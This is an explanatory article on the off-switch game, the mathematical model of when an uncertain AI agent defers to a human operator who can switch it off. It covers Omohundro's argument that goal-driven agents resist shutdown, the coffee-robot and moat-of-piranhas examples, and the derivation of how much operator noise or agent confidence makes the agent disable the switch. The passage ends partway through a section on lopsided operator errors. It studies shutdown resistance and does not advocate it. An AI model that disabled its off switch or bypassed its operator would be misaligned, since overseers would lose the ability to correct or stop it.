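# Off-switch games: when an AI agent lets a fallible operator switch it off

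## What is the off-switch game, and why would an unsure agent defer to a rational operator?

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a single choice by an AI agent that a human operator can switch off. The agent can act for the operator at once without giving her a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016; published in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017) to work out when such an agent has a reason to wait. Their main result is that an agent that serves the operator but is unsure what she wants can do no better than wait, provided she always decides in line with what the action is worth to her. Papers on the game call the agent the robot, or R, and the operator the human, or H.

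### Why an agent with a fixed goal resists shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines under control by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he took little comfort from the idea. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, objected that people who still propose an off switch, a seemingly simple safeguard, assume a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to anticipate its use.

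The argument behind that complaint owes much to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example, which he explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built only to play chess. Once someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any course of action that ends in shutdown scores very low by the robot's own measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot on an errand, in a line that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Neither robot needs a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because staying switched on helps it achieve nearly any goal.

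A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. When an agent does not know which outcome an action will bring, it can calculate the action's expected utility, written E[...], by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the coffee robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Setting out then has an expected utility of 0.9 with a working switch and 1 with a disabled one. Unless disabling the switch itself lowers the robot's score, the robot gets a higher expected utility by disabling it, however small the chance that someone would press it.

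Omohundro argues that AI systems will come to behave as if they maximised expected utility. He appeals to a theorem of microeconomics, on which an agent that does not behave this way is open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such flaws from themselves, but this prediction is contested. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, remarks that nothing in the transformer, the architecture of present language models, obviously corresponds to a rule of maximising expected utility. The theorems about the off-switch game assume that the agent follows this rule.

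An agent forbidden to disable its off switch may still find another way to stop people from using it. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, reports that the logician Moshe Vardi proposed giving a robot the goal of fetching the coffee while not disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could keep to the letter of that goal by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, in which legislators have failed for thousands of years to close every loophole against clever people with a strong reason to find one. The comparison proves nothing about machines, but it explains why he and his co-authors sought a design that gives the agent no reason to look for loopholes.

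### Serving someone whose wishes the agent does not know

In that design the agent maximises the operator's utility and has no goal of its own, such as fetching coffee or playing chess. It does not know her utility function because, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, she cannot write it down correctly. Russell uses the term "assistance game" for any situation in which a person acts on her preferences and a robot aims to satisfy them without knowing what they are. The technical name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which comes from another 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and the same three colleagues.

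The name distinguishes the approach from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone behave and infers what she is trying to achieve. Russell describes two differences. First, a program that learns a helicopter pilot's aims can adopt them and fly the helicopter itself, but a household robot that watches someone's morning routine should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee. Second, the person knows the robot is there. A surgeon with a robot student will explain what she is doing and point out mistakes to avoid, which she would have no reason to do if she were operating alone. Russell (2017) accordingly says that under optimal play in such games, the robot has an incentive to ask questions before acting and the human has an incentive to teach.

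In an example from Russell's book, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents, but Robbie the robot starts out with no idea of her valuation. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she does better to make one of each. In the game's solution, Robbie infers from this choice that she values the two goods about equally (a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents) and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. If she made two staples, he would make 90 staples, for a total of $50.60. Harriet's best choice therefore depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and solving the game determines both her choice and his interpretation.

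The off-switch game is an assistance game in which the operator can communicate only yes or no. It also formalizes the idea of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and three colleagues studied in a 2015 paper. According to Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, a corrigible agent must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, understand that it may be flawed, and have no incentive to resist its creators. Papers on the off-switch game often use "corrigible" in a weaker sense, for an agent that does at least as well by waiting for the operator as by acting or switching itself off. An agent can be corrigible in this sense for one proposal and operator but not for another.

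### The moves and the payoffs

Let U be the value of the proposed action to the operator. Switching the agent off is worth 0 to her, so she is better off with the action if U is positive and without it if U is negative. The agent moves first, either acting or waiting. In this model, acting means going ahead without oversight in any way, including by disabling the switch. If the agent waits, the operator either switches it off or lets it carry out the action. The agent and the operator share the following payoffs:

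| Agent's move | Operator presses the switch | Operator does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The operator knows U. The agent has only a belief about U, which is a probability distribution over its possible values, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. The operator's policy, π(U), is the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her.

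Acting has the expected value E[U], and switching off has the value 0. Waiting brings U if the operator allows the action and 0 if she stops it, so its expected value is E[π(U)U]. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the margin by which waiting beats the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so there is a second way to write it:

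Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }

The first term in the brackets is what the agent gains by waiting instead of acting, all of it from cases where the operator stops the action. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, all of it from cases where she allows the action. The agent has a reason to leave the switch alone when Δ is positive, and to bypass the operator or shut itself down when Δ is negative.

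In Russell's example of the game, Robbie is now a personal assistant who can book Harriet into an expensive hotel, but he is quite unsure whether she will like the hotel and its price. He believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so if he could only book or drop out, he would book, with a 40 per cent risk of making Harriet unhappy.

If Robbie had only those two options, his uncertainty would not affect what he does. He would make the same booking if he believed the hotel was worth exactly 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward can replace every uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as before. Much AI research has ignored uncertainty about objectives for this reason. This reasoning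 no longer applies when someone who knows the objective can switch Robbie off, because her decision gives him information about U.

### A switch that lightning presses

The value of waiting depends on who or what presses the switch. If the press has nothing to do with U, as when lightning strikes the machine, waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. When E[U] is positive, acting is worth more, unless p is 1 and the two tie. When E[U] is negative, switching off is worth 0, which is more than waiting, unless p is 0 and the two tie.

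In the hotel case, suppose Harriet decides by tossing a coin. Waiting is then worth 5 and booking is worth 10, so Δ is −5. Robbie is as unsure of her wishes as before, but his uncertainty gives him no reason to consult her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a parallel with a paper by Soares and colleagues, who tried to build acceptance of shutdown directly into the utility function. At best, they got an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

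### The theorem for a rational operator

An operator is rational in the paper's sense if she allows the action exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her, so π(U) is 1 for U ≥ 0 and 0 for U < 0. In Theorem 1, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove two things about the case where the operator is rational.

1. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives: Δ ≥ 0.
2. If the agent's belief gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0, waiting is strictly best: Δ > 0.

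If the hotel is worth 35 to Harriet, she lets the booking through, and waiting yields the same 35 as booking outright. If it is worth −25, she stops the booking, and waiting yields 0 instead of −25. In general, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, so it is better than acting when U is negative, better than switching off when U is positive, and never worse than either. An agent that thinks U could be positive or negative therefore expects more from waiting than from either alternative.

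In symbols, put the rational policy into the second formula for Δ. The factor 1 − π(U) is 0 when U ≥ 0, so only negative values of U contribute to the first term. The factor π(U) is 0 when U < 0, so only positive values contribute to the second. This leaves

Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

where Pr stands for probability and the upright bar means "given that". The first term is the chance that the action is harmful times its average harm in that case. The second is the chance that it is beneficial times its average benefit. Neither can be negative, which proves part 1. If both chances are above zero then both terms are positive, and so is the smaller of them, which proves part 2.

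For the hotel, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet will like the booking, with an average value of 30, and a 40 per cent chance that she will not, with an average loss of 20. Russell calculates that waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Booking outright is worth 10, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula also gives 8, the smaller of 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18.

A comparison with lightning shows where the 18 comes from. A rational Harriet stops the booking 40 per cent of the time. Lightning that stopped it just as often would make waiting worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The frequency of shutdown is the same, yet waiting for Harriet is worth three times as much. In general

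E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far permission and value rise and fall together. For lightning the covariance is 0. For Harriet it is 12, and without it Robbie would book.

The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but not its size. Neth gives a second version of the hotel example, in which the assistant's belief runs from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90 per cent sure the booking is welcome. The table compares this version with Russell's original, a mirror image of the original, and a belief that rules out harm. The operator is rational in all four cases.

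| Belief about U (all values equally likely) | Act | Switch off | Wait | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent would otherwise switch itself off. It too has a reason to ask, since Harriet may want a hotel that looks like a bad choice. In the third row, the incentive is still positive but only a sixteenth of its size in the first. Δ depends on the product of the risk of a bad booking, which falls from 40 per cent to 10, and the average loss, which falls from 20 to 5.

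Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted Δ for a Gaussian belief. Δ grows with the spread σ, vanishes as σ goes to 0, and shrinks steeply as the mean μ moves away from 0. By the formula above, Δ is about 0.40σ when the mean is 0, about 0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation from 0, and less than 0.009σ at two. A fairly confident agent still prefers to wait for a rational operator, but so slightly that a small disturbance could eliminate the preference.

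### Deference as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a known theorem, that information has a non-negative expected value. Neth sketches the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone must choose among several actions and can first learn, at no cost, which of several possibilities E is the true one. For each E she will then choose whichever action f has the highest expected utility given E. Good showed that

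Σ Pr(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum runs over all the possibilities, and each maximum over all the actions. On the right is the value of choosing now, and on the left the value of learning first. The left side cannot be smaller, because she remains free to ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger whenever some answer would change her choice.

In the off-switch game, the actions are to go ahead or to stop. The best choice is to stop if U is negative and to go ahead otherwise. A rational operator makes that choice, so her decision reveals whether U is negative. Waiting for it is therefore worth exactly as much as being told the sign of U and then choosing well. Robbie's Δ of 8 is the value to him of one truthful answer from Harriet.

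Neth thinks the analogy is weaker than it looks, partly because Good's theorem applies only to expected-utility maximisers who are certain that they will conditionalise, meaning that they will revise their probabilities by the standard rule when they learn something. An agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading if the agent uses a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or if it works with ranges of probability instead of exact figures. Exact conditionalising is also computationally intractable in general, so real agents will at best approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to a failure of its own updating will in some situations do better to refuse information.

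These are fair points about agents that hear the operator's answer and then decide for themselves. They do not apply to the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, so long as the operator is rational. In that game her decision is final, and the agent has nothing to update. Waiting also does at least as well as each alternative at every value of U, so the agent can safely wait whatever its attitude to risk, and without exact probabilities. Neth distinguishes the two readings in a footnote. If the operator's answer takes effect automatically, the threat to deference comes from his other objection, that her answer may not reflect what she wants. This objection challenges the theorem's premise that she is rational in the required sense, or at least that the agent can be sure of it.

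### An agent that is already certain

The coffee robot is an example of an agent that is certain U equals some number u. The averages then drop out of the definition, leaving Δ = π(u)u − max{u, 0}. There are two cases.

- If u ≥ 0, the best alternative is to act, and Δ = π(u)u − u = −u(1 − π(u)).
- If u < 0, the best alternative is to switch off, and Δ = π(u)u.

Neither expression can exceed 0. For a beneficial action, Δ equals 0 only if the operator is certain to allow it, and for a harmful one only if she is certain to stop it. (If u = 0, Δ is 0 for any operator.) This is the paper's Corollary 1: an agent with no doubt about U finds waiting optimal if and only if the operator is rational. Equation 4 in the preprint swaps the two cases. As printed, they would make Δ at least 0 for every operator, which contradicts the corollary they are meant to prove.

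For an agent that is certain what the operator wants, deferring to a perfect operator is optimal only in the sense that it is as good as deciding for itself, because she can tell it nothing it does not already believe. Even a small chance of operator error makes deferring worse. If Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10, and Harriet would press the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, Δ is −0.1 and he books without asking. He believes that any press would be an error and that he serves her better by preventing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this as the right conclusion for an agent that does know precisely what the operator wants. The danger lies in agents that are certain but wrong. An agent that treats the objective its designers wrote down as the whole truth has this kind of certainty.

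"The Off-Switch Game" attributes the incentive to defer to the agent's uncertainty about the operator's preferences and her effectiveness at choosing in accordance with them. In the hotel example, both are needed. Δ is 8 when Robbie is unsure and Harriet is rational, but it falls to 0 if Robbie is certain and to −5 if he is unsure but Harriet decides by coin toss.

### What the model takes for granted

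Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of situations with many more people, machines and moves. They expect the core insight to hold in richer models, but their theorem does not prove this. Several of the game's simplifications directly affect the result.

The game consists of one decision that affects no later choice, so the agent cannot learn from a press and need less advice next time, and the operator cannot use a press to teach it something for later decisions. Waiting also carries no penalty. Russell notes that if Harriet's time is valuable, Robbie has to be more uncertain before it makes sense to bother her. In Neth's version of the hotel example, where Δ is 0.5, an interruption that reduced her payoff by 1 would make booking without asking the better choice.

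In the game, the operator knows what the agent proposes and what it is worth to her. In practice, each side may know things that the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch would be useful even with an agent that knew the operator's utility function perfectly, because the agent might lack some fact that she has about the world and so choose a course that she knows to be disastrous. But the agent may also know facts that she doesn't, and then her "no" is weaker evidence about U.

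We assume here that U really does come from the distribution the agent has in mind. Suppose instead that Robbie believes U lies between 0 and 100, when Harriet might in fact detest the hotel. He then calculates that Δ, his expected gain from asking, is 0. He has no positive reason to ask, even though this is when asking would help Harriet most, and the slightest drawback to asking or doubt about her judgement would lead him to book without asking.

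The operator's decision is the agent's only source of information about U, which "The Off-Switch Game" names as an important limitation. If Robbie could find out from Harriet's old travel diaries whether she would like the hotel, he could disable the switch, read the diaries, and then book or drop out accordingly. That plan is worth 18, the same as waiting for her, so Robbie no longer has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

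The game has one agent and one operator, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow that at the extreme the pair might represent all AI systems and the whole human race. The operator never makes mistakes. The argument that waiting is never worse than the alternatives depends on this being true at every value of U. If there is even one value at which she might stop a good action or let a bad one through, waiting is worse than some alternative in that case, and the agent then has to weigh the benefit of her judgement against the harm from her mistakes.

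## How erratic can the operator be before the agent stops deferring?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. It would be irresponsible, they say, for the car to show the child a big red off switch. It is very clear that the car should drive safely to the school. Its driving may be faulty, but a toddler would struggle to understand the fault, much less respond to it sensibly. The obstacle is the child's limited capacity to reason, so the argument would not justify hiding the switch from an adult with a physical disability.

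In the game's terms, the car's belief about U has a small spread, and the child's decisions carry almost no information about U. Most operators fall between the toddler and the perfectly rational Harriet. How erratic an operator can be before the agent stops deferring to her depends on how her mistakes relate to U.

### An operator who errs less when more is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that human decision-making is complex and hard to model, and they consider only one very simple kind of error. Their noisily rational operator allows the action with probability

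π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The odds that she allows the action are therefore exp(U/β) to 1. The noise β is in the same units as U and sets how large a value has to be before she reliably responds to it. When U is close to 0 she errs about half the time, but then little depends on her choice. If the action is worth β or −β, she makes the wrong decision 27 per cent of the time. The error rate is 12 per cent at twice that value, 5 per cent at three times and under 1 per cent at five times.

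As β falls to 0, her errors disappear and she becomes the rational operator of the earlier theorem. As β grows without limit, U/β approaches 0 whatever the action is worth, and her choice becomes a coin toss, the case where Robbie's Δ was −5.

This formula, called Boltzmann rationality, is standard in research on learning from human behaviour. (Many papers there use β for the reciprocal, so a larger β means a more rational person.) *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification based on entropy. Many patterns of choice can fall short of the best by the same average amount. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing else about how the person chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the formula's practical and theoretical appeal but points out that other models of noisy choice are also plausible. In a random-utility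 model, for example, random errors disturb the value a person attaches to each option, and she then picks whichever option looks best.

### Two opposing terms

To calculate Δ for such an operator, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about U is normal (Gaussian), with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They use a property of normal distributions that statisticians call Stein's lemma. If X is normal and f is a smooth function with slope f′, then

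E[X f(X)] = μE[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)]

Δ is the smaller of two gains from waiting, one over acting and one over switching off. The lemma turns them into

E[−U(1 − π)] = −μ(1 − E[π]) + σ²E[π′]

E[Uπ] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

Both expressions contain σ²E[π′], so which is smaller depends on the remaining terms, −μ(1 − E[π]) in the first and μE[π] in the second. If μ is positive, the first term is negative and the second is positive, so the first expression is smaller. If μ is negative, the signs reverse and the second expression is smaller. The proof swaps these two cases in both the preprint and the published version, but the formula that follows is correct.

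Let C be the event that the operator overrides the agent's best guess. When μ is positive the agent's best guess is to go ahead, so C means that she presses the switch. When μ is negative its best guess is to stop, so C means that she lets the action through. The result, Theorem 2 of the paper, is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The subtracted term is what the agent would lose if it were overridden at random, as often as the operator overrides it.

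The first term is the benefit of the operator intervening in the right cases. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the operator is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more to her, and E[π′] averages that slope over the agent's belief. For a normal belief, σ²E[π′] equals the covariance between permission and value. In the hotel example, this covariance was the whole difference between Harriet and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe E[π′] loosely as a measure of the operator's rationality. Because the first term multiplies E[π′] by the agent's uncertainty, σ², an operator's good judgement adds little when the agent is already nearly sure.

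Robbie's belief in the original hotel example has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 28.9. The table below gives the two terms for a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Noise β | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 41.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
| no limit (coin toss) | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

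Noise in Harriet's decisions does harm mainly through the first term. If she tosses a coin instead of choosing rationally, the chance that she stops the booking rises only from 36 to 50 per cent, but her decision no longer depends on what the booking is worth.

For a noisily rational operator, the average slope is

E[π′] = (1/β) × E[π(1 − π)]

The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to allow and to stop the action, and it approaches 0 as her decision becomes certain. Her judgement can therefore be useless to the agent either because she is so erratic that 1/β is tiny or because she is so predictable, given what the agent believes, that it learns nothing from asking her.

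Theorem 2 holds for any smooth policy, however the operator errs. It implies that the agent never waits for an operator whose average slope is negative, meaning that on the whole she becomes more likely to press the switch as the action gets better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports that an earlier paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), represents its non-rational human as one who minimises utility. Benavoli et al. call this assumption counterintuitive. A utility-minimising operator allows exactly the harmful actions, so an agent that knows this has no reason to defer to her.

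### What the agent does when it stops waiting

When Δ is negative, the agent does not defer. It acts without asking if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative, because acting is worth μ and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the car with the toddler detects a problem with its brakes and expects driving on to do more harm than good. In the model, the car then stops without consulting the child, who might wave it on. An operator's unreliability gives the agent a reason to make the decision itself, whether it expects harm or benefit. When it expects harm, this makes it more cautious than the operator would have been. The safety worry is the other case, where the agent expects its action to be beneficial and disables the switch.

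If μ = 0, the second term vanishes and Δ = σ²E[π′], which is positive for every finite β as long as the agent has any doubt. An agent that leans neither way therefore waits even for a very erratic operator, because it loses nothing by being overridden at random and the operator is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### The exact limit

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary between waiting and not waiting for three values of μ. Their theorem does not give it as an explicit function of β, since E[π′] and Pr(C) both depend on μ, σ and β together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a formula for it on the way to their results about several agents under one overseer. With a normal belief and a noisily rational operator, Δ ≥ 0 if and only if

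|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

and Δ is exactly 0 only when the two sides are equal. Read as a limit on the operator's noise, the condition is β ≤ σ² / (2|μ|).

The proof only needs to cover μ ≥ 0, where the agent's best alternative to waiting is to act. A noisily rational operator is as likely to allow an action worth −5 as to stop one worth 5, or in general π(x) + π(−x) = 1. Changing the sign of every value of U in the agent's belief therefore swaps the agent's gain from waiting instead of acting with its gain from waiting instead of switching off. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it stays the same. The sign change also makes a negative mean positive, so the result for negative μ follows from the result for positive μ.

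In that case Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of acting:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − E[U] = −E[ U / (exp(U/β) + 1) ]

The next step is to split the fraction into two factors:

U / (exp(U/β) + 1) = W(U) × exp(−U/2β), where W(U) = U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β))

The function W is odd, meaning W(−x) = −W(x), because changing the sign of U changes the sign of W's numerator and leaves its denominator unchanged.

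The other factor, exp(−U/2β), can be absorbed into the agent's belief. Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential gives another normal curve with the same spread, moved sideways and rescaled. Here the curve moves down by σ²/(2β), so its new mean is

m = μ − σ²/(2β)

The incentive to defer is then

Δ = −K × E[W(X)], where X is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ

and K is a positive number that cannot affect the sign.

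The last step is to find the sign of E[W(X)]. We can pair each positive value x with −x. Their contributions have opposite signs and cancel when the two values are equally likely. This happens when m is 0, so Δ is then 0. When m is positive, x is always more likely than −x, so the average of W is positive and Δ is negative. When m is negative, the reverse holds and Δ is positive. So Δ is at least 0 exactly when m is at most 0, which is the condition μ ≤ σ²/(2β).

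For positive μ, Δ equals −Pr(press) × E[U | press], so the agent waits if it would expect the action to be worthless or harmful after learning that the operator had pressed the switch. At the limit, learning of a press would lower its estimate of U from μ to exactly 0. Beyond the limit, it would still expect the action to be worthwhile after a press, so it prevents the operator from stopping it.

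### How much error different agents tolerate

For Robbie, with μ = 10 and σ = 28.9, the limit is β = 28.9²/20, or about 41.7. An operator this noisy allows a booking worth −20 to her about 38 per cent of the time. Robbie still loses nothing by consulting her, even though her decisions are not much better than chance.

If the agent's belief has the same mean of 10 but a standard deviation of 5, the limit drops to 25/20 = 1.25. An operator at this limit allows an action worth −5 about 2 per cent of the time. If she is any more erratic, the agent books without asking. Zero is now two standard deviations below the mean, so a press of the off switch can bring the agent's estimate down that far only if she hardly ever presses by mistake.

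| μ | σ | Largest β at which the agent waits | She then allows an action worth −5 | She then allows an action worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 47% | 38% |
| 40 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 38% | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 27% | 2% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 2% | less than 0.001% |

The operator is as likely to misjudge a gain as a loss of the same size, so the last two columns also give the chance that she stops an action worth 5 or 20. The noise limit is inversely proportional to the mean, so an agent that expects four times as much from the action tolerates a quarter of the noise. The limit is more sensitive to the agent's uncertainty, because it is proportional to the square of the spread σ, and halving σ also cuts it to a quarter.

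Near the limit, waiting and acting are worth almost the same to the agent. Agrawal and his co-authors describe an agent that controls an advertising campaign and a marketing manager who can stop it. The agent's belief has mean μ = 0.48 and σ = 1, and the manager's noise is β = 1, so the largest mean at which the agent waits is 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.49, and launching the campaign at once is worth 0.48. If the mean were slightly higher, just above 0.5, the agent would launch without asking.

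In the formula, an irrational human and an overconfident agent are a single condition under which deference weakens, because the agent compares the operator's noise with its own doubt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists them as two conditions. No value of β above 0 is safe for every agent, because a confident enough belief makes Δ negative. The toddler's car is an example of warranted confidence, and few people would want it to behave differently.

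The agent does the same calculation whether or not its confidence is warranted. An agent whose designers gave it a σ of 5, when the evidence justified 28.9, would tolerate about a thirty-third of the noise that it should. Neth raises this as an objection to the whole approach. The off-switch game was meant to save designers from having to specify what the operator wants, since an unsure agent would defer to her and so avoid the consequences of the designers' errors. Any belief that allows for both harm and benefit is enough to make the agent defer to a rational operator, but deference to a fallible one depends on the details of the agent's prior belief about her preferences. Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct reward function. This seems right as a criticism of any claim that deference is guaranteed. But the threshold shows that the quantity a designer has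 to get right is the ratio of σ² to |μ|, and a prior that is somewhat too wide will err on the side of deferring.

When σ is 0 the limit is also 0 (unless μ is 0 too), which matches the earlier corollary about an agent that is already certain. Benavoli and colleagues reproduced this with machine-learning models. They ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent received 30 noisy choices from a simulated person, estimated her utility function from them, and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. Agents that kept a probability distribution over her utility function sometimes deferred, and which of three methods they used to compute it made relatively little difference. An agent that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. It had no better grounds for certainty than the others, because the data were equally noisy for all of them, but it had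 no way to represent its uncertainty.

### What the limit takes for granted

The exact form of the operator's noise matters little, provided that her errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Benavoli and his co-authors replace the Boltzmann rule with a random-utility model with normal errors, and they derive the value of deferring in closed form. Their formula doesn't give a boundary as simple as σ²/(2β), but the boundary can be found numerically. With μ = 10 and σ = 28.9, the most erratic operator for whom the agent still waits allows an action worth −20 about 38 per cent of the time, the same as under the Boltzmann rule. With σ = 5, that operator allows an action worth −5 about 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent under the Boltzmann rule.

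Assuming a normal belief changes the limit on β more in some cases than in others. Robbie's belief in the original example is uniform, and using that belief gives a limit of about 43 instead of 41.7. In Neth's version, where every value from −10 to 90 is equally likely, the normal approximation gives 10.4, but the uniform belief gives about 6.6. A normal curve with the same mean and spread leaves some probability for bookings much worse than −10, which even an erratic operator is likely to stop. With a rational operator, Δ would be about 1.1 under the normal curve but is only 0.5 under the uniform belief. A confident agent's tolerance for error therefore depends heavily on the probabilities it assigns to the worst outcomes, which μ and σ do not fully determine.

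The assumption that errors shrink with the stakes does more work still. Neth considers an operator who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whatever the booking is worth. This would be the case if Robbie sometimes misheard "yes" as "no" over a bad line. A better line might solve that problem, but Neth thinks it harder to rule out that people lie about what they want, or deceive themselves. In his version of the hotel example, booking at once is worth 40. Waiting is worth

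(1 − ε) × 0.9 × 45 − ε × 0.1 × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

so Robbie stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A noisily rational operator at the limit for the same belief gets about 8 per cent of her decisions wrong. Robbie can accept so many more errors from her because most of them concern bookings that hardly matter to her either way, whereas a misheard answer is as likely to cost him a booking worth 90 as one worth 2. In the original hotel example, where he is much less confident, the contrast is mild. He tolerates a fixed error rate of up to 31 per cent, and a noisily rational operator who errs about 36 per cent of the time.

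In two studies, higher stakes reduced people's mistakes only slightly or not at all. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four errors of judgement, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate) and the neglect of base rates. The students worked for no incentive, for standard laboratory payments or for very large sums. The very high stakes made them take 40 per cent longer to respond, but their performance improved only very mildly or not at all. *Stakes and mistakes* examines people who received inheritances when a parent died unexpectedly. Larger inheritances made investment mistakes less common, but the effect was tiny. It estimates that a person would have to inherit 87.6 million Danish kroner, or 11.8 million euros, before home bias in investment disappeared.

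The noisily rational operator is far more responsive than the people in these studies. If the value of an action rises from β to 10β, her error rate falls from 27 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because she knows what the action is worth to her, while the students and the heirs had to work out what was good for them. An operator who knows she hates the hotel may press the switch more reliably the more she hates it. But an operator who has to work out whether a complicated proposal is good for her is more like the students and the heirs, and the limit σ²/(2β) is probably too generous for her.

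The operator's errors can also be systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) replaces the Boltzmann rule with a model that allows for consistently suboptimal people, and this model predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments. The first step of the proof relies on a symmetry that no longer holds if the operator is biased towards pressing the switch or towards not pressing it.

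Finally, the formula assumes that the agent knows β. Whether the agent waits depends on how much noise it attributes to the operator, which may differ from the noise in her actual decisions. Suppose Harriet's β is 20 but Robbie takes it to be 50. That exceeds his limit of 41.7, so he books the hotel without asking, although asking her would have been worth 3.2 more, according to the table of the two terms.

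## What if the operator's mistakes are lopsided or come from limited ability?

An operator can mistakenly stop an action that would have helped her or allow one that will harm her. The threshold σ²/(2β) depends on these errors being symmetric. But a nervous supervisor may stop anything unfamiliar, and a tired one may approve everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives the two kinds of error separate probabilities and shows that they affect the agent's choice very differently.

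### A fallible operator as a rational player with the opposite goal

The paper starts from the fact that game theory assumes rational players, while the human in the original model makes mistakes. It calls an operator p-rational if she makes the best choice with probability p. She can only press or not press, so when she misses the better option she takes the worse one, just as someone trying to minimize her own utility would. A p-rational operator with utility function u therefore behaves exactly like a rational player whose utility function is u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p.

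The agent is now uncertain about the operator's fallibility as well. The Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in game theory, turns uncertainty about the rules of a game into opening moves by a fictional player called Nature. Here Nature picks the value of U and then the operator's utility function, and the agent sees neither move before it makes its own.

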